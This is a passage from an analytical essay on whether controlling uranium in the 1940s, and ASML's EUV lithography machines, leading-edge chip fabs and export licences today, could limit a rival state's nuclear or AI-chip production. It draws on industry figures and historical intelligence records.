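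That bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium. Shamberg reports that the extraction plant recovered plutonium equal to only 0.01% of the uranium it processed, so one bomb required processing about 60 tonnes of uranium. The programme needed more than that because a reactor cannot run without a full charge of fuel. But the total was still in the low hundreds of tonnes, and the mines had produced more than that by the end of 1947.

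The Soviet government needed a great deal of ore and labour to produce its uranium. In 1947 the Central Asian mines and mills processed 176,600 tonnes of ore to get 66 tonnes of uranium, or about 2,700 tonnes of ore for each tonne of metal. By the start of 1950 they employed more than 18,000 people, and their output in 1949 was roughly 11 kg of uranium per worker. No private company would have stayed in that business, but Stalin wanted a bomb as soon as possible and could use forced labour.

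Most of the ore came from Eastern Europe, not from the deposits that Groves had identified as the long-term danger. The region supplied about three quarters of the total in 1947 and 1948, and more than four fifths in 1949. The Central Asian mines alone would have reached Groves's 100-ton minimum early in 1948. Without the Eastern European ore, the first test would have come later, perhaps by a year or two, but the Trust would still not have prevented it.

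### How the 97% misled American analysts

Confidence in the ore monopoly also distorted American estimates of Soviet progress. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes evidence from a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. The plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The calcium was suitable for making uranium metal, and each month's shipment was enough to make 60 tons of it.

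In June 1947 the CIA's analysts set aside the calcium evidence because a project of the size it implied would need more uranium than they believed the Soviet Union had. Their figures for Soviet reserves rested on prewar geology. The calcium evidence did overstate output in 1947, when Soviet-controlled mines produced about 23 tonnes of uranium a month, but by 1949 the mines were producing 98 tonnes a month.

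In July 1948 the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reported to President Truman that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. It raised the projected number of bombs the Soviet Union might build but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one. The CIA repeated that date five days before the first Soviet test.

Even well-known deposits were hard to judge. According to a State Department note on the estimate of 1 July 1949, Soviet supply was 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, which contains at most about 720 tons of uranium, and the Saxon deposits were expected to run out in about a year. Actual supply in 1949 was over 60% higher than that maximum. Saxony and the neighbouring East German fields remained in production until 1990, and in 1967 Wismut mined 7,110 tonnes, nearly three times what the estimate had projected for the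 whole Soviet programme up to 1957.

### What a determined state could obtain at any price

The Trust's experience suggests judging any chokepoint by how much a determined state could obtain if it ignored cost, used poor materials and searched for new sources, compared with how much it needs and how soon. The owner's share of current output shows only how hard it would be for an ordinary customer to buy elsewhere. In 1945 such a state needed a few hundred tonnes of uranium within three years, and the Trust's 97% market share did not rule that out.

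A high market share can make a chokepoint look stronger than it is. While good ore is cheap, nobody has a reason to mine poor ore, so the poor deposits produce almost nothing. Once one buyer controls the good ore, anyone shut out has a reason to develop those deposits. The three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory hold the same 97% share of their market today, and China's memory makers may be in a similar position to the Fergana mines.

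The comparison with chips is limited because a first bomb takes a small, fixed amount of uranium. A large arsenal takes much more, so ore seems to have mattered for longer in building one. Mellor argues that the Soviet Union reached parity with the United States in the 1970s only after it opened a rich Siberian deposit in 1968, though East German output was near its peak then, so ore was probably not the only constraint. An AI project may resemble the arsenal more than the first bomb. If it needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators, a rival that can make 3% of the world's supply may still fall far short. There is no agreed minimum for AI comparable to Groves's 100 tons.

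### Would an authority with inspectors have done better?

A defender of the 1946 plan could reply that the Trust was much weaker than the Atomic Development Authority the plan proposed. The Trust could buy only from willing governments and had no right to enter Soviet territory or Saxony. The Authority would have had surveyors in every country, and any national mine, whatever its share of world output, would have been what *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called a "red light", or warning sign.

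The Soviet record supports this reply in one important way. Poor ore is expensive partly because it takes so much digging, and digging is hard to hide from inspectors with access. At the Central Asian recovery rate in 1947, 100 tonnes of uranium required about 270,000 tonnes of ore. Western intelligence learned a good deal even from outside. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* reports that in 1946 Britain knew that a ten-ton rail car of Jáchymov ore left for a Soviet uranium plant every ten days. Inspectors inside the country could have compared such shipments with the mines themselves, instead of with prewar estimates of what the ground contained.

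However, this is mainly an argument for access, which does not require the authority to own the ore. *The Franck Report* proposed a lighter arrangement in which resident inspectors would measure what each mine produced and every country would receive a ration too small for large-scale production of bomb material. The scientists admitted that such a small ration would also rule out nuclear power. A ration would also have to account for stockpiling, because a country allowed 20 tons a year could save up Groves's minimum in five years.

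Any of these arrangements would last only as long as the host government let the inspectors stay. If it expelled them, its progress would again depend on how much uranium it could mine, whatever the cost. The 1946 board never estimated how long a state would need to secure enough uranium. The Soviet Union took a little under three years from the start of its search in Saxony to reach an adequate supply in 1948, using captured stocks and the mines of occupied countries. A state with only poor ore at home would have needed longer, but it would have known from the start that a bomb was possible and that uranium was worth mining at any cost.

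## Makers of EUV lithography machines

ASML built every EUV machine that chipmakers use in production, a larger share than the 97% Groves reported for uranium in 1945. The Soviet Union got around the Trust by finding ore elsewhere. To get around ASML, a country would have to build its own extremely complicated machine, which China has been trying to do since about 2019. But unlike uranium, which a bomb programme uses up, a lithography machine can print wafers for ten years, and chipmakers already own hundreds of them.

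### How the machine makes and steers its light

The shorter the wavelength of the light, the finer the lines a lithography machine can print. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nm, and EUV machines use 13.5 nm. No ordinary lamp produces enough light at that wavelength, so EUV machines produce it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. As Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described it in a March 2026 interview, the laser hits each droplet three times. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third is strong enough to make it emit EUV light. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), this happens 50,000 times a second and heats the tin to 200,000 °C.

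Glass and even air absorb EUV light, so the machines use curved mirrors instead of lenses and keep the light in a vacuum. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, whose faint reflections add up. Even a good mirror loses about 30% of the light. After ten mirrors less than 3% is left (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), so a weak light source means long exposures and few wafers an hour.

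The mirrors direct the light onto a mask, the patterned plate for one layer of the circuit, and project a smaller image of the pattern onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions while the light sweeps an area of 26 by 33 mm, which limits a die to about 850 mm². The wafer then shifts for the next sweep. Patel puts the acceleration at about nine times gravity. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nm, so most of the moving parts need to be accurate to less than a nanometre.

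### Why only one firm sells them

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. The company told Reuters that it took nearly two more decades and billions of euros of research before EUV produced commercial chips in 2019. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese makers of lithography machines, never brought an EUV model to market. A new competitor would have to spend for many years to win a share of a few dozen sales a year. Each machine costs about $250 million according to Reuters, or $300–400 million according to Patel.

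ASML relies on other companies for some of the hardest parts, and on its own plants in the United States for others.

| Part | Maker | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Cymer, an ASML subsidiary | San Diego |
| Laser that hits the tin | Trumpf | Germany |
| Mirrors | Carl Zeiss | Germany |
| Stage that moves the mask | ASML | Connecticut |
| Stage that moves the wafer, and final assembly | ASML | The Netherlands |

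The mirrors are especially slow to make. Zeiss says they take months, and Patel says each machine has about 18. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work. He says there are more than ten thousand suppliers in all. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

ASML can therefore expand only slowly. The website Live in the Future, citing Reuters, reports that ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025. In its July results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard machines. It planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85 machines, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. In March, Patel had expected ASML to only slightly exceed 100 machines a year by the end of the decade.

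Even the faster plan is too slow for chipmakers. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML was looking in October for ways to go beyond the 2028 increase, and that some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. *Gudeng flags EUV supply constraints as advanced-chip expansion accelerates* (Huang, 2026) reports that the head of Gudeng, a Taiwanese supplier to chipmakers, said getting EUV machines had become a bigger constraint than building fabs. ASML also has room to raise prices, although TSMC has resisted, according to *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026).

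A newer "High-NA" model prints finer lines and costs more than $350 million. It has little effect on AI chip output today. *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck* (Leong, 2026) reports that Samsung plans to use it in volume for memory by 2028, and TSMC plans to use it in volume from 2030.

### What the machines already installed could print

Nearly all AI computing power comes from chips whose logic dies were made with EUV machines. Huawei's chips are the main exception, but they too depend on ASML, whose DUV machines, according to Patel, equip all of China's most advanced fabs. An owner of ASML would therefore have some influence over almost every AI chip.

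An authority that owned the maker of EUV machines could not restrict AI chips alone, because the same machines print phone and PC processors and ordinary memory. Halting sales would affect every company planning a new fab that needs them, whatever chips it meant to make.

How soon a halt would reduce AI chip output depends on how many machines that output requires. In the opening example, Nvidia's 2026 production needed about 280,000 logic wafers. Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres, with lower numbers for denser processes, although the labels no longer measure any part of the chip. According to Patel, a 3 nm wafer, the kind used for Rubin, has about 20 EUV layers. Each layer takes one pass through the machine. He assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time.

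| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EUV passes needed | 280,000 wafers × 20 layers | 5.6 million a year |
| Passes one machine can do | 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 | about 590,000 a year |
| Machines needed | 5.6 million ÷ 590,000 | about 9.5 |

Ten machines would therefore be enough for a year of Nvidia's logic. The number of layers is probably too high for 2026, because most of this year's chips are Blackwells, which TSMC makes on a close relative of its 5 nm process. Live in the Future gives 10 to 14 EUV layers for 5 nm, and at 12 layers Nvidia would need six machines. Another Live in the Future article reports an estimate of 25 layers for one version of TSMC's 3 nm process. With 25 layers and the pessimistic 364,000 wafers from the opening example, Nvidia would need about 15 machines.

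Memory needs EUV too. In Patel's figures for one gigawatt of Rubin data centres, the 3 nm logic takes 1.1 million EUV passes of about 2 million in total. Scaling up the ten machines in the same proportion gives 17.

Patel estimates that each gigawatt of new data centres a year requires three and a half machines. If an accelerator draws 2 kW, including its share of cooling and networking, 5.9 million of them need 11.8 gigawatts, or about 41 machines. This is more than in the example, probably because it also covers the processors and networking chips around the accelerators, and because yields are lower than in the example.

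Patel estimates that 250 to 300 EUV machines are installed worldwide. If there are 275, a year of Nvidia's chip production would occupy between 6% and 15% of them. Most are presumably in Taiwan and South Korea, where the largest users have their main fabs, and others are in the United States and Japan. ASML has sold none to China.

On these numbers, halting sales looks like a weak way to limit AI chip production. If chipmakers printed only AI chips, the machines they already own could support 7 to 16 times Nvidia's 2026 output, though other equipment and materials would run short before production reached that level. On the middle estimate, a country with 30 machines, about a tenth of the total, could expose every wafer Nvidia needs this year, including those for memory.

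The halt would still restrict growth. If ASML delivered 65 machines this year and then stopped, chipmakers would have about 340 at the end of 2028 instead of about 535. Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029, once AI has taken over much of the capacity that now serves phones and PCs. The authority could therefore limit AI computing fairly well in the 2030s but could do little to limit next year's chip production.

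### How far withheld service would shorten this

An owner of ASML could also stop servicing the machines ASML had already sold. EUV machines need a lot of maintenance. For example, chipmakers have to replace the mirror nearest the tin droplets because debris gradually coats it. ASML earned €3.3 billion from service and upgrades in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of its sales. This indicates how much customers value ASML's help, but the figure includes work on DUV machines and optional improvements, so it doesn't show how long they could manage without that help.

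No chipmaker is known to have run a large set of EUV machines for years without ASML's support, so the rate of decline is a guess. To see how much the guess matters, suppose that 275 machines lose a fixed share of their remaining capacity each year and that chipmakers give AI chips priority on whatever still works.

| Capacity lost each year | Years until it falls to 41 machines | Years until it falls to 17 machines |
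|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Even if half the capacity disappeared every year, chipmakers could keep making AI chips at the 2026 rate for roughly three or four years. The authority would gain control within about a year only if capacity fell very fast.

Chipmakers could slow the decline by taking parts from idle machines. If they needed 17 machines out of 275, they would have about 16 of every part for each machine they kept running. The Chinese EUV project already salvages parts from older ASML machines, according to Reuters. A country with few machines would have much less to strip. If it started with 30 and lost half its capacity each year, it would fall below the capacity of 17 machines in about ten months.

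The authority might have a faster option, since Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely. If that worked everywhere, a halt could take effect within days, and the size of the installed base would hardly matter. But it would work best as a surprise, because a government that expected a dispute could order its fabs to disconnect the machines beforehand, and other governments would do the same after the first use.

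Servicing might be more useful as a reason for the authority's staff to be in the fabs. ASML's engineers visit because chipmakers need them. The 1946 board wanted something similar for research reactors, where inspectors would also offer useful advice.

### What Chinese fabs print without EUV

The time a state would need to replace ASML depends on whether it must match EUV or can get by with DUV. China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, uses DUV multi-patterning, and Epoch AI estimates that its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Rubin uses. SMIC therefore needs about two wafers to print as many transistors as TSMC prints on one, before counting its lower yield.

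Epoch expects the density gap to stay at about two to one until 2030. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser, but increasing density further with DUV would take more and more passes per layer. Huawei has already adapted to these limits. Its 2025 chip had two logic dies of about 665 mm², and this year's has two of about 400 mm², probably because smaller dies yield better on SMIC's process.

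Halving a chip's density may reduce its performance by more than half. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested falling back on 7 nm chips if EUV machines ran short, noting that Nvidia's 7 nm A100 does about a third as much arithmetic as a B100 at the same numerical precision. Patel replied that the real gap is much wider because large models run on hundreds of chips, data moves far more slowly between chips than within one, and with less dense chips more data has to move between them. He said Blackwell, for example, runs some models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper. But Nvidia makes both on the same generation of process, so this example mostly shows the value of better design and networking, some of which a DUV chip could also have. Patel still thought chipmakers might return to 7 nm if demand for computing became strong enough.

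Epoch thinks memory currently limits Huawei's chip output more than logic does, so that small output is also a poor guide to what DUV machines can support. A state with enough memory and DUV machines could make many mediocre AI chips.

For now most of those DUV machines would have to come from ASML, but that has begun to change. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relays a report in The Information that a state-backed company in Shanghai has started mass-producing immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of DUV. The first were due this year at SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s and put ASML's share of the market at 98.7%.

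The forecast now looks too slow, although "commercial scale" is still some way off. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Patel found about 100 a year by 2030 plausible but called any such estimate "a shot in the dark".

### China's own EUV programme

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished an EUV prototype early that year. A team that included former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered ASML's machines, with Huawei coordinating thousands of engineers across many firms and institutes. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made any working chips. According to James, it still had not done so as of August 2026.

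In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that its output is just over 15 W and that 90% of its components are Chinese. The company hopes to commercialise it in three to five years. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the prototype's specifications list more than 100 hours of continuous operation, while a fab needs a source that runs nearly all year.

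ASML's sources produce about 500 W, by Patel's figure, so Langdao's is more than 30 times weaker. That would make it useless to a commercial chipmaker, but perhaps not to a state that ignored cost, as Stalin did with uranium. If output falls in proportion to power, a machine with a 15 W source would handle about two wafers an hour. At 20 passes per wafer, it would finish nearly 900 wafers a year, enough logic for about 18,000 accelerators at the yield in the opening example. Fifty such machines could supply enough for over 900,000.

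That assumes every other part of the machine works as well as ASML's, and China seems to be furthest behind in those other parts. The people who spoke to Reuters named the optics as the main weakness, because the researchers could not get mirrors like those from Zeiss. More machines can make up for a weak light source, but not for mirrors that blur the pattern, because each machine would print the same bad dies.

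Forecasts of when China will succeed differ by many years, partly because they describe different achievements.

| Achievement | Expected date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 | Government target, reported by Reuters |
| Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 | People close to the project, reported by Reuters |
| Working machines, but not many | 2030 | Patel |
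| Usable domestic machines | After 2030 | Epoch AI |

South Korean specialists are more doubtful. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts do not expect a viable Chinese machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, thinks China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects need to show results. Ahn also pointed to a Chinese DUV machine announced some years ago and said there was still no sign of it in mass production. The DUV deliveries reported in July weaken that precedent.

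After making a first working chip, China would still have much to do before volume production. Patel says ASML took five to seven years to get EUV into mass production after it worked in the laboratory. If China takes as long after making its first chips in 2028 or 2030, it will reach volume production between 2033 and 2037. It may well be quicker. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV exists. It also has parts to copy and former ASML staff.

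Control over EUV chips would start late and might be brief. If the authority cut off sales and service at the start of 2027 and half the installed capacity disappeared each year, AI chip output would fall below its 2026 level around 2030. It would then have perhaps three to seven years of real control before China had EUV machines in volume. If existing machines lasted longer or China moved faster, it might have almost none. China could also expand its DUV production throughout.

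### What export licences have achieved

Governments have already tried to control ASML's sales without owning the company. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block exports of EUV machines to China, and ASML told Reuters that it has never sold one to a customer there. The United States widened its controls on chipmaking technology in 2022, and restrictions now also cover some DUV machines.

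The restrictions have kept new EUV machines out of China for eight years. The clearest result is SMIC's density gap, and three people familiar with the Chinese project told Reuters that the restrictions had held back Huawei's production of advanced chips. An outright owner of ASML could hardly have done better.

The controls have been less effective for older machines. ASML could still sell China some DUV models, such as the NXT:1980Di, according to *Lithography systems*, heise online's report on ASML's 2025 results. Second-hand sales are also hard to stop. Reuters found older ASML equipment on sale at auctions in China as late as October 2025, and its sources said that networks of intermediaries sometimes hid the final buyer of parts. The Shenzhen prototype also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, so control of ASML alone would not have cut off its supplies.

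The restrictions also gave China a strong reason to build its own machines. It might have tried anyway, since its government wanted a self-sufficient chip industry, but it began a drive to recruit foreign semiconductor experts in 2019, the year after the American pressure started, with signing bonuses starting at about $420,000. A global halt would give the same reason to every country that now relies on ASML, including Japan, South Korea and the United States. These countries have more of the relevant skills than China had in 2019, and several of ASML's suppliers are located there.

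### Whether buying ASML would be enough

ASML is a listed company, so the authority could in principle buy it on the stock market with the Dutch government's consent. ASML earned €5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is €20 billion a year at that rate. Assuming a price of 25 times annual earnings, which is not extravagant, the company would cost about €500 billion.

Buying ASML would give the authority the designs, the assembly halls, the service organisation and Cymer. The purchase would not include Trumpf, and it would include only ASML's stake of just under a quarter in Zeiss's chip-optics business. The authority might want to buy the rest of that business as well, because nobody else makes mirrors good enough for an EUV machine. Even if it didn't, Zeiss would have a commercial reason to cooperate, since it has no other large customer for the mirrors. The greater danger is that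 a government would forbid a supplier to deliver.

Most of the value is in people who know how to make the parts work together. ASML told Reuters that it lets only selected employees see EUV knowledge. Some of that knowledge has still leaked. Reuters' sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, many of them recently retired. Non-disclosure agreements are hard to enforce across borders. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but the defendant filed for bankruptcy and still works in Beijing with government support.

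Training staff from many member states would make it even harder for an international authority to keep secrets. But if the authority kept only ASML's present staff, it would remain in practice a Dutch company with American and German parts, and China in particular would have little reason to trust it.

The authority would also need export licences. The Dutch government could refuse to let finished machines leave the country, and the American government could block exports of light sources from San Diego. Unless both governments gave up those powers by treaty, either could stop the authority's deliveries to a country it disliked. If both supported a worldwide halt in EUV sales, they could impose one through licensing, without buying ASML.

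## Leading-edge chip fabs

An owner of fabs could restrict AI chips without restricting other chips, which an owner of ASML could not do. A fab makes each chip from the designer's layout, so the fab's owner can see what it is making and refuse the order. Fabs are therefore the closest match to the plants that made bomb material in the 1946 plan.

### Who can make AI logic dies

Every AI accelerator needs logic dies, which only a fab can make. HBM and EUV are not always necessary, since Huawei sells an accelerator without HBM and SMIC prints Huawei's logic dies without EUV. An authority that owned every fab able to print accelerator logic dies could stop all AI chip production.

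| Company | Main sites for advanced logic | Capacity, wafers a month | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Tainan, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in Taiwan; Phoenix, Arizona | Over 260,000 on 3 nm and 2 nm by late 2026, plus the 5 nm family | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Meta |
| Samsung | South Korea and Texas | Not disclosed | Some for Tesla and Nvidia |
| Intel | Arizona, Oregon and Ireland | About 40,000 at its newest Arizona fab when fully running | Few so far |
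| SMIC | China, mainly Shanghai | 60,000 on 7 nm and better in 2026 (forecast) | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Huawei | China | Uncertain | Its own |
| Rapidus, a start-up | Hokkaido, Japan | No volume production yet | None |

TSMC's figure comes from a Taiwanese newspaper report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). Intel's comes from Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. SMIC's is a deliberately conservative estimate from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

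Buying TSMC alone would give the authority almost all of today's AI logic, but perhaps not for long. In the opening example, Nvidia's 2026 chips need about 23,000 logic wafers a month, less than 60% of the capacity of Intel's newest fab. If Intel's yield on such large dies were half of TSMC's, it would need about 47,000 wafers a month, slightly more than that fab can make. Nvidia would first have to redesign its chips for Intel's process, which could easily take a year or more. Samsung is another alternative. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung has won orders, shared with TSMC, for two Tesla AI chips and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain.

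The authority would therefore need to own the advanced fabs of at least four companies, in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. It would also have to watch Huawei and Rapidus.

### How much of the output is AI chips

TSMC started about 205,000 wafers a month on its 3 nm and 2 nm processes in the first half of 2026, based on the middle of the reported range. The table shows the opening example's yearly wafers divided by that capacity and by the 260,000 wafers a month expected from early in the fourth quarter. The higher wafer count allows for lower yield and failed packages.

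| Capacity | Wafers a year at that rate | Nvidia's share at 280,000 wafers | Nvidia's share at 364,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205,000 a month | 2.46 million | 11% | 15% |
| 260,000 a month | 3.12 million | 9% | 12% |

Counting other AI chip designers would raise these shares by 30% to 50%. But the capacity figures leave out TSMC's 5 nm family, which is used to make the Blackwell chips that account for most of Nvidia's output this year, and including it would lower the shares. So AI accelerators probably take between a tenth and a fifth of TSMC's advanced wafers, roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

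Chiam and colleagues estimate a much higher share for TSMC's 3 nm process, with AI taking just under 60% of output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures include the processors and networking chips that surround the accelerators but exclude the 2 nm lines, where many phone chips are going.

They also seem to assume far fewer accelerators per wafer. In one of their scenarios, TSMC moves a quarter of this year's 437,000 smartphone wafers to AI and gets about 0.7 million more Rubin chips, or 6.4 per wafer, compared with 21 in the opening example. Lower early yields and the supporting chips may explain much of the gap. At 6.4 per wafer, Nvidia would need about 920,000 wafers for its 5.9 million chips, or 30–37% of the capacity in the table.

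Even on that higher figure, most of the production an authority took over would be unrelated to AI. The 3 nm lines also make processors for Apple's iPhones and Macs, Qualcomm's and MediaTek's phone chips and some of Intel's PC chips. TSMC reports more than 500 customers and 12,000 products. The authority would have to decide how many wafers each customer received, in a year when Chiam and colleagues expect the 3 nm lines to run above their rated capacity.

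If the authority owned only the lines that print AI chips, TSMC could convert other lines to print them too. TSMC is already converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm, and Tom's Hardware reports that 85–90% of the tools carry over. AI designers also move to a new process every few years, so the authority would have to keep acquiring newer lines.

Making AI chips in the same fabs as phone and PC chips has one political advantage. While wafers are scarce, a cap on AI chips would help phone and PC makers by freeing wafers for them, whereas a halt in EUV sales would hurt them.

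### What an owner could do at once

To have a chip made, a designer sends the fab a file describing every layer, and the fab prints the chip using masks specific to that design. The fab's owner can stop a chip from being printed there by refusing to order its masks or put them in the machines, while still printing phone processors on the same lines.

The authority would need a rule for which designs to refuse. Die size is a rough guide, since AI designers favour very large dies. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC expects shipments of dies over 500 mm² to rise sixfold between 2022 and 2026. But a size limit alone would be easy to evade. Huawei has already switched to smaller dies, and other designers could do the same to get under the limit. The fab's engineers could also check the layout for large blocks of repeated arithmetic units and for the wide connections that high-bandwidth memory needs.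 Some chips would still be hard to classify, such as Nvidia's largest gaming chips, which do similar arithmetic on dies of about 750 mm².

If the owner stopped work on every AI wafer in its fabs, accelerator shipments would start to fall after about ten weeks, once the wafers that had already left the fabs ran out. If it stopped only new wafers, shipments would start to fall after five or six months, because a wafer goes through some 5,000 steps, usually over three or four months. The fall would come later if designers had saved up finished dies.

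The owner could also cap AI chip production without halting it. It would do better to limit total computing power than the number of wafers, because each new generation of chips gets more computing power from a wafer, so a wafer limit would loosen over time.

Wafers are easy to count compared with accounting for uranium in a separation plant, but good dies are harder to count because only tests show which ones work. Suppose a fab gets 42 good dies from each wafer, a 70% yield, but its managers report 36, a 60% yield. Over 280,000 wafers, they could divert 1.68 million working dies. That is enough for 840,000 accelerators, or about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times Huawei's expected output for 2026. An owner could prevent this by running the tests itself and destroying the rejects.

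### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

TSMC had most of these powers when it made dies that ended up in Huawei's AI chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei received more than 2.9 million of these dies, in violation of American export controls. Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, and Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in one of these chips.

At about 665 mm² per die and a 70% yield, TSMC would have needed roughly 52,000 wafers to make these dies, almost a fifth of what Nvidia needs for all of 2026. Patel and colleagues count about 1.3 million Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, containing two million dies or slightly more. The TSMC dies alone would have been enough for all of those chips.

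TSMC must have known how many wafers it had printed and what the design looked like, but it failed to establish where the dies were going. Patel and colleagues say Huawei has used shell companies to order from TSMC, and in September 2025 they believed Huawei was still getting networking chips and data-centre processors that way.

An authority that refused all AI designs would be less exposed to this kind of deception, because it would not matter who placed the order. If it allowed some customers to have AI chips, it would have to track the dies after they left the fab. TSMC also had a commercial reason to accept a large order, and an authority set up to limit AI chips would not have that reason.

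The case also shows how long dies can support chip production after a fab stops making them. Huawei stockpiled its TSMC dies, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips this year. The Belgian uranium captured in Germany gave the Soviet Union a similar head start.

### What SMIC could make if the others stopped

If an authority took over TSMC, Samsung and Intel, China could still build on its own logic chipmaker, SMIC. SMIC's best process is about half as dense as the one TSMC uses for Rubin, but the company's advanced capacity is growing. Patel and colleagues estimate that capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

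The paper describes SMIC's yields as poor but gives no figure. It attributes them to an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as Huawei's. SMIC has mostly used its advanced lines for phone processors, which are smaller and make better business sense.

To see the effect of yield, suppose SMIC devoted all 60,000 wafers a month to Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm². Each chip needs two dies and has about half the computing power of an H100.

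| Assumed yield | Chips per wafer | Chips a year | H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 15 million | 7.7 million |
| 50% | 36 | 26 million | 13 million |

On paper this is between a third and a little over half of what Nvidia will produce this year. The chips would do worse in practice, since large models would have to run on many more of them. Huawei also could not get nearly enough memory to make that many. Epoch AI expects it to make only 1.5 million chips in 2026, half of them without HBM. Owning every fab outside China would not worsen that memory shortage.

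An authority that kept selling processors to Chinese phone makers might help SMIC concentrate on AI. Patel and colleagues point out that companies such as Xiaomi and Oppo have their phone processors made at TSMC, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips.

Huawei's own fabs could add more. The company was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, spending $7.3 billion, up from almost nothing in 2022. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reporting that the fabs they believe Huawei owns could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. The forecast is weak evidence of what those fabs make now, because many of them were still under construction at the time.

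Countries without a company like SMIC would need much longer. *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis* puts the cost of a large leading-edge fab at $20–30 billion. A determined state could find the money, but experience is harder to obtain. Intel, which once led the industry, was relying on TSMC by 2024 to make its most advanced processors and AI accelerators. Even TSMC cannot add production lines quickly, because it must finish the buildings before it can install equipment. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for another two years.

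### Whether a state could hide a fab

The exclusive right to run fabs would be worth little if states could build others in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. Their argument weakens if dangerous AI comes to need fewer or simpler chips, because a smaller and less advanced fab would then be enough. They add that even this fab would be larger and easier to find than a data centre holding the chips it was built to make.

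The argument is convincing for a secret copy of TSMC's 3 nm lines, which need EUV machines, but less so for a small DUV fab run by a state that does not care about cost. TSMC classes a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month as a "mini-fab". A plant a tenth of that size, making chips like the Ascend 950 at a 30% yield, would produce about 260,000 chips a year, or 130,000 H100-equivalents. These would not be frontier chips, and they would still need a supply of memory, but together they could make a large training cluster.

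A state would have to secretly obtain the machines for such a fab and a steady supply of chemicals and spare parts. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which would make this harder.

Misusing a known fab would probably be easier. An unauthorised AI chip line would be a much less obvious "red light" than an unauthorised mine. Patel and colleagues say that the DUV machines ASML has been allowed to sell to China can print 7 nm chips. Fabs around the world use machines of this type to make 28 nm chips for cars and appliances. Converting a 28 nm line would take other tools and a lot of skill, but an inspector could not tell from the building and the lithography machines alone which kind of chip the line was making.

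The authority could avoid the problem by taking over every fab with such machines, but it would then own much of the ordinary chip industry as well. Otherwise it would need inspectors in fabs it did not own.

### TSMC's Arizona plant as a test of transfer

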